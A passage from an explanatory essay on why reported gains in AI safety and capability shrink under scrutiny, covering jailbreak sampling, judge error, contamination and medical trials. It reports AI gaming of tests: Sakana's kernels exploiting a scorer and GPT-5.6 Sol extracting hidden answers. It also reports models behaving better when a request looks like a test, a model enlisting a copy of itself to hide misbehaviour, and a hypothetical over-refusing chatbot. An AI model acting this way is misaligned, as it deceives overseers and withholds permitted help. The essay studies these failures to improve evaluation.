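| 100 | 95.2% | 39.4% | 59% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | under 1% |

The relative reduction shrinks because no rate can exceed 100%. The old chatbot gets close to that limit first, and the retrained one then catches up. The absolute difference instead grows from 2.5 percentage points at one attempt to 56 points at 100 attempts, then almost disappears at 1,000.

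Every row describes the same two chatbots. The first row applies to people who ask once, and a later row applies to someone who keeps trying. The developer could also report the average number of attempts needed to get the first harmful answer, which is 1/p. Retraining raises it from 33 to 200, a sixfold increase that doesn't depend on how long the tester persists.

### When some requests fail more easily than others

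In practice, some requests are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer, so we have to apply the formula to each request and average the results. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes the average success rate within k attempts as 1 − E[(1 − p)^k], where E is the average over requests. We can't calculate this from the average failure rate alone.

Here are three ways in which retraining could lower the average from 3.0% to 0.5%:

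| Pattern of failures | Reduction at 1 attempt | At 10 | At 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests have the same failure rate | 83% | 81% | 59% |
| One request in ten fails 30% of the time, and retraining lowers this to 5% | 83% | 59% | under 1% |
| One request in ten fails 30% of the time, and retraining fully fixes five in six of these | 83% | 83% | 83% |

In the second pattern, retraining makes the weak spots harder to hit but leaves all of them in place, so a persistent tester still finds them. In the third, retraining removes most of them. A test with one answer per request gives the same result for all three patterns. To tell the patterns apart, the developer has to send each request many times and record the results separately for each request.

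*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why success rates on sets of problems often approach 100% slowly, even though the chance of repeated failure on any one problem falls exponentially. A few problems have tiny success rates and take very many attempts to solve. According to *More Bang for the Buck*, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts then falls roughly as k^(−α), where α depends on how common those tiny rates are. If α is 0.5, it takes 100 times as many attempts to cut that share tenfold. The same arithmetic applies to harmful answers. If many requests each have a very small chance of producing one, the share that has done so at least once keeps rising slowly with more attempts, so a safety test that stops at 100 attempts may miss failures that would appear at 10,000.

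Chouldechova and colleagues observed such differences when they asked a Llama 2 model each of 100 requests 49 times under each of the settings from the 2023 paper. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. This could happen because some requests were much more likely to succeed than others. If each had succeeded 20% of the time, almost all would have had a success within 49 tries. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance to requests that had practically none before. The researchers conclude that the high scores came from generating varied responses and counting a request as a success if any of them succeeded, not from the settings alone.

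### Asking again as a baseline

If a method gets 50 tries per request, its baseline needs 50 tries too, for the same reason that competing methods need equal tuning budgets. The simplest such baseline is sending the unchanged request 50 times.

In 2024 Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They allowed each method about 50 tries per request but gave the unchanged requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the comparison, the unchanged requests scored 0.31, the best method scored 0.88, and most of the other methods scored below 0.6. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unchanged request 50 times at a high temperature, the score for unchanged requests rose to 0.83.

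Chouldechova and colleagues did not have the original study's judge, so they warn against comparing 0.83 directly with 0.88. They do expect the two judges to agree on most responses. Even with this caveat, much of the best method's apparent advantage probably came from extra attempts.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that repetition also matters at an ordinary temperature. They put 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model. With one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 answers per request, their rubric-based judge, a language model that follows written scoring instructions, found at least one success for half of the requests. If all requests had the same success rate, that rate would be about 0.7% per answer, and a test with one answer to each of 50 requests would show no successes about 71% of the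 time. Finding no successes in such a test is therefore weak evidence of safety under repeated use, as the rule of three also suggests.

The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. On another model, one method scored 32% with one response per request, while a second scored 64% with up to 25. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each method up to five, the first scored 66% and the second 16%. They had also cut the number of separate searches the second method could run, and they did not repeat the experiment, so we can't tell how much of the reversal came from changing the number of attempts.

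### Requests that do not test for harm

Comparing two rates that count the same number of attempts can still mislead if the test requests don't match what the headline describes. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests intended to violate AI companies' usage policies, and in some categories the models answered 80% to 94% of the requests on the first try. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps and another about how adult websites structure their subscriptions.

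They checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. They judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails, without asking it to do so. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 0.80 in this category for two OpenAI models and presented it as a failure to enforce the policy. That conclusion doesn't follow when answering only one of the ten requests would clearly break the policy.

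The same problem could affect the developer's reported 83% reduction. Suppose that 6 of the old chatbot's 12 "harmful" answers were harmless replies to harmless requests, and that the retrained chatbot now refuses those requests. If its 2 remaining "harmful" answers really are harmful, the number of harmful answers fell from 6 to 2, or by 67%. The other 6 cases are needless refusals, but the developer would count them as safety improvements.

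Scores for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare. If a test has easy requests about crime and hard ones about hate speech, success rates may differ because of the difficulty of the requests rather than the model's weaknesses.

The choice of test can decide whether a change seems to make a model safer or less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four open models on ordinary tasks and tested them with 1,840 unsafe requests from four collections. After training on school mathematics, Llama-8B gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on one collection, SORRY-Bench, but more often on another, BeaverTails-Intent. The same judge scored the answers to both.

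### How a judge's mistakes enter the score

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. The true positive rate is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. For one answer per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the score we should expect:

expected score = (true positive rate × true rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − true rate))

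Suppose retraining leaves the rate of harmful answers at 3.0% but makes the chatbot begin them with an apology. The judge catches 90% of harmful answers from the old chatbot but only 30% from the retrained one, and never flags a harmless answer. The expected scores are 0.9 × 3.0% = 2.7% before retraining and 0.3 × 3.0% = 0.9% after. The developer reports a 67% reduction, although the true rate hasn't changed.

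A change of style can strongly influence a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

A judge's mistakes can also make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose that retraining lowers the true rate of harmful answers from 3.0% to 0.5%, and that the judge catches every harmful answer but also flags 1% of harmless ones. The expected share of answers flagged then falls from 3.97% to 1.50%, a reduction of 62% instead of the true 83%. After retraining, two thirds of the flagged answers would be harmless.

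The chance of a false positive grows with repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 harmless answers is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. Nguyen and colleagues use this calculation to show that a judge accurate enough for single answers can still be unreliable when testers require only one success among many answers.

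A comparison of two systems can be unfair even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both give harmful responses half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of each system's responses. The judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, so that system scores 0.46. For the second system, the rates are 90% and 30%, so it scores 0.60.

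They also cite a published case in which changing the judge reversed which of two real models was more vulnerable to an attack. With a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of goals against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT-based judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### From 96.0% to 2.7%

The largest disagreement between judges in these studies is in the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. They tested eight attack methods on three open models with 50 requests, or 150 cases per method, and scored the results with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third is the rubric-based judge, which checks whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

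| What the judges scored | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric-based judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method with the highest keyword score | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Average of all eight methods | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Unchanged requests, 100 answers each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The method in the first row ranked first of eight by keyword matching and last by the rubric. On one of the models, Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 responses that the classifier's scoring program had selected and found that 31 only restated the request in English. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. For this method, keyword matching therefore measured the absence of a refusal and gave very little information about harm.

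The classifier did not always fall between keyword matching and the rubric in strictness. For one method, it counted no successes in 150 cases, while the rubric-based judge counted 56. Some of these disagreements may be mistakes, and others may come from different definitions of success.

The 2.7% may not be the true rate, because nobody has checked the rubric-based judge against human labels in this setting. Nguyen and colleagues say that all three procedures used the same generated responses, but it is not fully clear from the records which of several responses each judge received. For the unchanged requests, they read the answers themselves and estimated a success rate of about 42%, close to the rubric's 50%, but they describe this check as informal and subjective.

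Judges can also mark nonsense as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-4B, on multiple-choice science questions. Afterwards, it often answered unsafe requests with a single letter. LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, marked many of these letters as unsafe, so the score made the model look dangerous when it had lost the ability to answer properly.

This kind of mistake can also exaggerate the benefit of a safety method. In the same study, the Qwen-4B version with the best science score gave harmful answers to 48.7% of unsafe requests, according to LlamaGuard. With SafeLoRA, which limits how far fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, the rate for the best-scoring version was 5.8%, a reduction of 88%. But the researchers note that SafeLoRA also reduces the incoherence caused by this kind of training, so some of the reduction may be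 due only to LlamaGuard having fewer meaningless answers to misclassify as harmful.

They recommend measuring coherence alongside safety, and they used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to another language model. They also found that refusal and safety differ. All of their models complied with more requests than they answered harmfully, since a model can respond to an unsafe request with a warning or general information. For the smallest model, refusal and safety often moved in opposite directions during training.

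### Judges compared with people

Schwinn and colleagues checked four safety judges against 6,642 human labels. They used five attack methods to obtain responses from four open models, and a fifth judge selected the responses it considered harmful. People then rated the selected responses from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful.

People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or about 22%. The paper gives 78% for this count and 22% for the harmless one, but the counts are more likely to be right because the paper also says that the lowest harm ratings were the most common. The researchers then built a smaller set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. The four judges' average accuracy on this set was 53% or 57%, depending on which of the paper's two figures we use.

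These results come from unusually difficult responses, because a judge had already removed those it considered safe. They included most plain refusals, which other judges would probably have recognized too. The accuracy figures therefore don't apply to a typical mix of answers. Nobody labelled the removed responses, so the study also can't show how many of them were harmful.

Differences in the judge's errors between models and methods matter more for comparisons. On the unchanged requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from Gemma-27-B. To see how such errors affect a ranking, the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, this moved the apparently best method to last place. That method allows up to 10,000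 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to flag a harmless response. The correction removes only false positives, so the ranking can still be wrong if the judge misses more harmful responses from one method than from another.

Adding judges does not solve the problem. For some requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, especially if they have similar training data.

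### Validating the judge on each system

If we know a judge's error rates, we can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (score − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating the judge's error rates from a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. Their confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in both this sample and the test. In one of their examples, narrowing the interval to less than 10 percentage points takes about 200 human labels.

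For the chatbot whose harmful answers only became harder to detect, the correction works if the developer measures the judge's error rates on each version. It gives a harmful-answer rate of 3.0% both before retraining (2.7% ÷ 0.9) and after it (0.9% ÷ 0.3), so the false reduction disappears. If the developer measures the judge only on the old chatbot and uses its 90% detection rate for both versions, the corrected rate after retraining is 1.0% (0.9% ÷ 0.9). The developer still reports a 67% reduction, and the correction makes it look more trustworthy.

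Lee and colleagues show that a judge's error rates measured on one set of answers can be reused on another if its mistakes depend only on whether an answer is truly right or wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. He had judges mark two models' answers to exam questions and measured each judge's quality as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge.

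On biology questions, one judge's quality score was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, a gap whose 95% interval excludes zero. When Fiedler corrected the results using one set of error rates for both models, the correction could make the better model look worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the truth. The correction divides by the judge's quality score, so a low score magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. On mathematics questions, the same judge's error rates were more similar for the two models, and the problem was milder. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality separately for each model, with an interval. Even if the interval for the gap includes zero, the error rates may still differ.

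To validate a judge in the chatbot example, the developer first writes down what counts as harmful. People then label the answers the judge flagged and a random sample of those it passed, from both versions, without knowing which version produced each answer. The sample of passed answers is needed to find harmful answers the judge missed. With 800 answers in total, people could label them all and do without an automatic judge.

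Larger tests are harder to check because harmful answers are rare. If the retrained chatbot gives only 2 harmful answers and the judge catches both, the 95% interval for the judge's true positive rate runs from 16% to 100%. At a rate of 0.5%, the developer would need about 10,000 answers to find 50 harmful ones. Small false positive rates are also hard to measure. If the judge flags none of 200 harmless answers, its false positive rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three, which is three times the rate of harmful answers the developer wants to measure.

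If the headline figure counts a request as a success when any of many attempts succeeds, the developer also has to validate that count. People can read the flagged responses for each request and record whether at least one is truly harmful. Schwinn and colleagues advise testers to collect several flagged responses per request rather than stop at the first, since a single flag may well be a mistake.

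## When a score improves without the quality it stands for

The retrained chatbot's score can improve much more than its safety, even if the developer has dealt with every problem so far by using a fair baseline, several seeds, an equal number of attempts and a validated judge. Training may have taught the chatbot to satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, or the training examples may closely resemble the test requests. The chatbot may also behave better in tests than in daily use, or be safer only because it refuses so many requests that it has become less useful. More test data would not solve any of these problems, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading score.

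### Programs that seemed 100 times faster

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and repeatedly revise kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reported the company's claim that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

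The company's own paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), reported speed-ups of 50 times or more on a few operations. The median speed-up over all 250 tasks in the benchmark, KernelBench, was only 1.34 times. The paper's summary gave 1.52, the median for the 186 tasks on which the new kernel at least matched PyTorch. Leaving out the other 64 tasks had raised the median even before anyone questioned the kernels.

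Within days, outsiders tried and failed to verify the speed-ups. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, credits a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels. In a statement that Halfacree quotes, Sakana then admitted that some kernels had wrongly passed the correctness check because of a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. The company apologized and promised to revise the paper. According to Halfacree's original article, Sakana had already thrown out some early results because the system had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run.

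*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains that KernelBench was open to this kind of exploit because it ran the reference program before the new kernel, which let the kernel pick up the finished answer. In the simplest version, which Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes, the kernel does nothing. The scoring program reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds the reference answer, so it records a correct result and a very short running time.

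### What remained after correction

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, soon gave a preliminary correction. He expected gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1 to 2 times the original speed, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, a summary of a Nikkei Asia report.

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and found an average speed-up of 3.13. When they excluded the nearly 90 tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49. This was a new experiment with new kernels, so 1.49 does not directly correct the February results.

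The excluded tasks show that a kernel can have a huge speed-up even when the evaluation code works properly. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which only scales each row by one number. The PyTorch reference did not use this shortcut, and a kernel that did was 51 times faster. That kernel did real work, but it was compared with a weak baseline. The same operation had produced one of the largest speed-ups in the February announcement, about 57 times.

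Another task ends by converting a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. The list contains only one number, so its share is 1 whatever the input. A kernel that wrote in the 1 without calculating it ran 124 times faster than PyTorch. Its answers were correct, but this trick can't speed up a useful calculation. In an ordinary average over 200 tasks, one such result adds about 0.6 to the average speedup, which helps explain why excluding flawed tasks more than halved the gain.

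An outside team later reviewed the kernels that Sakana had published. For each of 59 KernelBench tasks, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest kernel listed as correct and had a language model inspect its code, moving on to the next fastest if the model rejected it. The team went through 450 kernels and found acceptable ones for 52 tasks, with a geometric mean speed-up of 1.13. (A few extreme ratios affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary average.) The team used Sakana's reported timings without rerunning the kernels, and the language model may have accepted some flawed kernels and rejected some sound ones.

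The corrected figures cover different tasks and use different kinds of average, so they can't be combined into a single speed-up. But they are all far below tenfold. A gain of 13% or 49% can still save a company money on processors that run all day.

### Catching an exploited scorer

Readers can check a kernel's running time against the shortest time the hardware allows. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns each, which takes about 137 billion arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so the multiplication needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can happen at the same time, so it doesn't add to the minimum. A kernel that finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds cannot have done the whole calculation.

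This check misses a kernel that skips only part of the work, or that skips most of it but runs slowly. When the team that reviewed Sakana's kernels tested its own systems, the speed limit caught few of the suspect kernels, and code review caught most. Removing the suspect kernels reduced one system's average speed-up from 5.34 to 2.85. Some of the removed kernels only called standard library functions, which is a legitimate way to speed up a program but not the skill the test was meant to measure.

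Telling a model not to cheat did not reliably prevent cheating. The team repeated its experiments on a smaller model with explicit instructions not to exploit the test. The number of attempts the reviewer flagged as exploits fell in two of the four setups but rose from 50 to 95 in another.

A more general check is to keep a second, hidden set of tasks that the system cannot use while improving its score. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* compares visible and hidden scores across thousands of attempts by coding agents. If the visible score rises and the hidden one doesn't, the system has probably learned something about the scorer. But if both sets share a flaw, exploiting it will raise both scores. The Stanford lab found that new exploits kept appearing after it fixed the known ones, and it advises people to read any high-scoring output, even if it has passed every automatic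 check.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Testers who find cheating must decide how to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this decision in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness, the software that presents the tasks and records the score.

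| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Changing only the scoring rule changes the result 24-fold for the same runs of the same model. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

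Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which may underestimate its ability, while counting them as successes assumes that it could have solved them all. Discarding the runs inflates the score if the model cheats mainly on tasks that it can't solve. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

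The same choice about how to count cheating can create a relative gain even when the new model solves no more tasks than the old one. Suppose an old model solves 40 of 100 tasks and never cheats. A new model solves the same 40, cheats on 30 and fails the rest. If testers count cheating as failure, both models score 40%. If they discard the 30 runs, the new model scores 40 out of 70, or 57%, a relative gain of 43%. If they count cheating as success, it scores 70%, a relative gain of 75%. A time horizon can magnify these differences, because when success falls slowly with task length, a small change in the success rate causes a large change in the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

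Testers can show how much a result depends on the rule for scoring cheating by reading the records of the runs and reporting the result under each rule, as METR did. But any cheating they miss counts as an honest success even under the strictest rule. METR also warns that the wording of the tasks and the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may not carry over to another test.

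METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on other evidence that included the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

### Training close to the test

A model can also score well because it has trained on the test items or on near-duplicates of them. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen by accident when test questions appear online and end up in the training text. A model trained on a test problem with different numbers, or in another language, may solve the test version without having become better at other problems.

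In the chatbot example, suppose that 300 of the 400 test requests have a close match among the examples used for retraining. The old chatbot gave 9 harmful answers to these 300 requests and 3 to the other 100. The retrained one gave none to the 300 and 2 to the other 100. Overall, harmful answers fell from 12 to 2, or by 83%, but on the requests without a match they fell from 3 to 2, or by 33%. With so few harmful answers, the 95% interval for that smaller figure runs from an 89% reduction to nearly four times the old rate. The developer needs to test many more requests without a match to learn whether the improvement extends beyond the training examples.

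One way to check whether a model was trained on the test items is to search its training data for them. A search for matching text finds exact copies but can miss rewordings and translations. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't search it, but they can test the model on items written after its training ended.

A model can score lower on new items because the old ones were contaminated or because the new ones are harder, so the comparison needs a second model. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested reasoning models, OpenThinker and the model it started from both did worse on the newer competition problems than on the older ones. OpenThinker led its starting model by 18.2 percentage points on the older problems and 18.7 on the newer ones, so the gain from its training carried over.

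FastCuRL's lead shrank on the newer problems in the same retest, but each test has only 30 problems, so the drop could be due to chance. Even a clear drop would not show whether FastCuRL had trained on the test problems themselves or only on similar ones.

Kernels can also fit a test too closely. Sakana's system tuned each kernel for speed on a single input size. When Lange and colleagues tried other sizes, the kernels for two simple operations lost some of their advantage, while the kernel for a block of an image-recognition network kept its advantage. A company that always uses the input size a kernel was tuned for gets the full speed-up, but it can't promise the same gain to customers who use other sizes.

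Safety results need fresh tests for the same reason. Defences that did well on a fixed set of attacks have often done worse on fresh tests. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) documents several cases. A fresh set of attacks can still miss a weakness if it is too similar to the old set.

### Behaving better when it looks like a test

Requests in safety tests often look artificial. They may be unusually blunt, follow a template or mention people and companies that don't exist. If a developer trains a chatbot on such requests, the chatbot may learn to be careful mainly when a request looks artificial. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

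The effect on the score can be large. Suppose the retrained chatbot responds to signs of a test in five out of six test requests and gives no harmful answers to those. On the rest, it gives harmful answers 3.0% of the time, as it did before retraining. Its overall rate on the test is then 3.0% ÷ 6, or 0.5%, and the developer reports an 83% reduction. In daily use, where these signs are absent, the rate has not changed.

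METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often understood its situation well and reasoned about the test environment. METR did not report a comparison between runs with and without such reasoning, so it is unclear whether recognizing a test changed the model's behaviour. The model also cheated fairly openly, so recognizing a test did not reliably lead it to behave well.

Testers could measure the effect by comparing answers where the model's written reasoning mentions a test with answers where it doesn't. But the most obviously harmful requests may also be the most obviously artificial, and a model might refuse them in any setting. It would be better for testers to write two versions of each request, one with the usual signs of a test and one that reads like a message from a real user, and then compare the model's answers.

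Suppose the retrained chatbot gives harmful answers to 2 of 400 test-like requests and to 10 of the 400 realistic versions, a rate five times higher (95% interval about 1.1 to 23). That would be evidence that the original test overstates the chatbot's safety. It would not show that the chatbot had recognized the test, because rewriting a request can also make it more persuasive or its purpose harder to see. If some realistic versions still contain signs of a test, the difference would understate the problem.

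METR is concerned that if testers detect much less misbehaviour in a future model, the model may have learned to avoid detection rather than improved. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, a model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had caught these incidents, since the same monitoring might also catch something worse. Records of real use are a valuable check because they don't depend on a test that convincingly imitates it, but they miss whatever the monitoring fails to detect. METR argues that outsiders can't use an ordinary pre-release test to determine whether a model has improved or learned to avoid detection, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

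### Safety gains that cost usefulness

A chatbot that refuses every request gives no harmful answers, but it is useless. Less extreme over-refusal is harder to notice if a developer reports only the reduction in harm. The table compares two invented ways of retraining the chatbot. Both reduce harmful answers by 83%. The developer has now also collected 400 harmless requests and a set of ordinary tasks to test both versions on.

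| Measure | Old chatbot | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to 400 risky requests | 12 (3.0%) | 2 (0.5%) | 2 (0.5%) |
| Refusals of 400 harmless requests | 4 (1%) | 8 (2%) | 60 (15%) |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 80% | 79% | 68% |

Version B may not have become any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It may only have become more cautious about all of them. We can separate the two with a simple model in which the chatbot gives every request a risk score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. Assume that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow two normal curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves measures how well the chatbot tells the two kinds apart, and is

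distance = z(share of harmful requests refused) + z(share of harmless requests answered)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. For simplicity, we count every risky request that did not lead to a harmful answer as a refusal. The old chatbot's distance is z(97%) + z(99%) = 1.88 + 2.33, or 4.2. Version A's is 2.58 + 2.05 = 4.6, and version B's is 2.58 + 1.04 = 3.6. Version B therefore tells harmful and harmless requests apart less well than the old chatbot did, even though it gives far fewer harmful answers.

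The old chatbot could match the 0.5% rate of harmful answers just by lowering its threshold. Its distance would stay at 4.21, so z for harmless requests would fall to 4.21 − 2.58 = 1.63, and it would refuse about 5% of them, compared with 15% for version B. Version A is better than the old chatbot on these figures, but this is uncertain because it depends on only 2 harmful answers. If version A's true rate were 1.8%, the top of the Wilson interval for 2 in 400, its distance would be 4.15, slightly less than the old chatbot's.

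Real chatbots don't fit this model exactly, partly because they can answer a risky request safely without refusing it. The developer can make a more direct comparison by adding the colleague's one-line instruction to the old chatbot and giving it the 400 harmless requests. If the instruction achieves most of the reduction in harm with few extra refusals, version B is hard to justify.

Refusals probably explain the fall in version B's task score. If it refuses 15% of the tasks and does the rest as well as before, its score drops from 80% to 68%. But another version might accept every task and give vaguer answers, and then only the task test would show the loss. Both measures are necessary, and both can miss problems. An ordinary task test may include few questions about medicines, chemicals or crime, where needless refusals are most likely. A set of harmless requests can be too easy if none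 resembles a harmful one.

A defence can add computing costs that don't show in a model's answers. Pratap and colleagues mention a published defence that makes a model measurably less useful on harmless requests and requires running the model several times for each prompt. A developer who reports only the fall in harmful answers leaves out the extra computing, which someone has to pay for on every request.

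## What became of very large first results

A large gain can pass every check a reader thinks of and still shrink when somebody repeats the study. Medicine has the longest record of how often this happens because Cochrane's reviewers have spent decades collecting trials of the same treatment and pooling their results, which lets researchers compare a striking early trial with later ones.

### Trials that found a fivefold effect

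In *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012) called an effect very large if it was statistically significant and had an odds ratio of 5 or more. The odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in the other. In the chatbot example, the odds of a harmful answer were 12 to 388 before retraining and 2 to 398 after it, an odds ratio of 6.2. The developer's 83% reduction would therefore count as very large.

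The researchers examined 85,002 sets of pooled results from 3,082 Cochrane reviews, each covering one comparison and one outcome. In 9.7% of the sets, the first published trial showed a very large effect. In another 6.1%, only a later trial showed one. For closer study, they randomly selected 250 topics from each of these two groups and 250 from the sets without any very large effect.

Pooling the very large results with other trials on the same question shrank the effect in 90% of cases when the result came from a first trial and in 98% when it came from a later one. For first trials, the median odds ratio was 11.88 before pooling and 4.20 afterwards. For later trials, it dropped from 10.02 to 2.60. On the logarithmic scale, a typical first result kept about 58% of its size and a typical later result about 41%. These figures probably understate the shrinkage, because the pooled estimates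 include the original trials' own results. Greater shrinkage is to be expected for later trials, since each followed a first trial that had not found a very large effect.

Most of the trials were small. A median of 18 patients had the outcome in the first trials and 15 in the later ones, and the chatbot study has 14 harmful answers in total. With so few events, results this large are especially prone to the winner's curse.

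Of the 500 topics with a very large effect, 46 (9.2%) still had one after pooling, with a P value below 0.001. (The P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the treatment had no effect.) Treatments in the other 91% may still have been useful. An odds ratio of 4.20 is a strong effect, and some pooled results may have stayed above 5 with weaker statistical support.

None of the 46 concerned deaths. Trials with very large effects reported on mortality less often than other trials, and on laboratory measurements more often. In the whole database, the researchers found only one treatment with a large, well-supported benefit for survival and no major doubts about the evidence. It was a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns whose lungs are failing. The database probably misses others. In Williams's article *Studies reporting 'very large' effects of new medical interventions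 frequently wrong*, Ioannidis points out that some treatments likely to have very large effects are never tested in randomized trials. For example, bystanders will always try to resuscitate a person who collapses in the street.

### Whether to run another trial

In *Very large treatment effects in randomised trials as an empirical marker*, Nagendran, Pereira and colleagues used the same database to examine whether a large enough effect makes further trials unnecessary. They looked for trials with a significant risk ratio of 5 or more, or 0.2 or less, on a review's main outcome. To make sure the second result was precise, they also required a later trial with at least 200 patients who had the outcome and 200 who did not. Only 44 of the 85,002 sets of results met all the conditions.

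The first trials had a median of 99 patients and 14 events. In 43 of the 44 cases, the later large trial found a smaller effect. In 19 cases (43%, interval 29% to 58%), it found no significant effect in the same direction. The researchers conclude that a rule of skipping further trials after a very large effect would be neither practical nor useful.

The P value of the first trial was much more informative than the size of its effect. When the P value was below 0.001, the large trial confirmed the direction of the effect in 19 of 21 cases. It did so in only 6 of the 23 cases with weaker first results. The 95% intervals for these two rates (71% to 97% and 13% to 46%) do not overlap, although both groups are small. The chatbot result has a P value of about 0.02, so it belongs with the weaker group despite its large ratio.

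Researchers can also measure how fragile a significant result is by counting how many patients' outcomes would have to be different for it to lose significance. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* reports that, among pooled analyses with significant results, the median count was 14 for large trials and 4 for small ones. For the chatbot, the count is 2, because the reduction would no longer be significant if the retrained version had given 4 harmful answers instead of 2.

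### First studies and pilot trials

First results that were not selected for being enormous also tend to be too large. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* predicted in 1976 that if researchers publish only the trials with large differences, the first few published will almost always overstate a new treatment's benefit, even when the treatment works.

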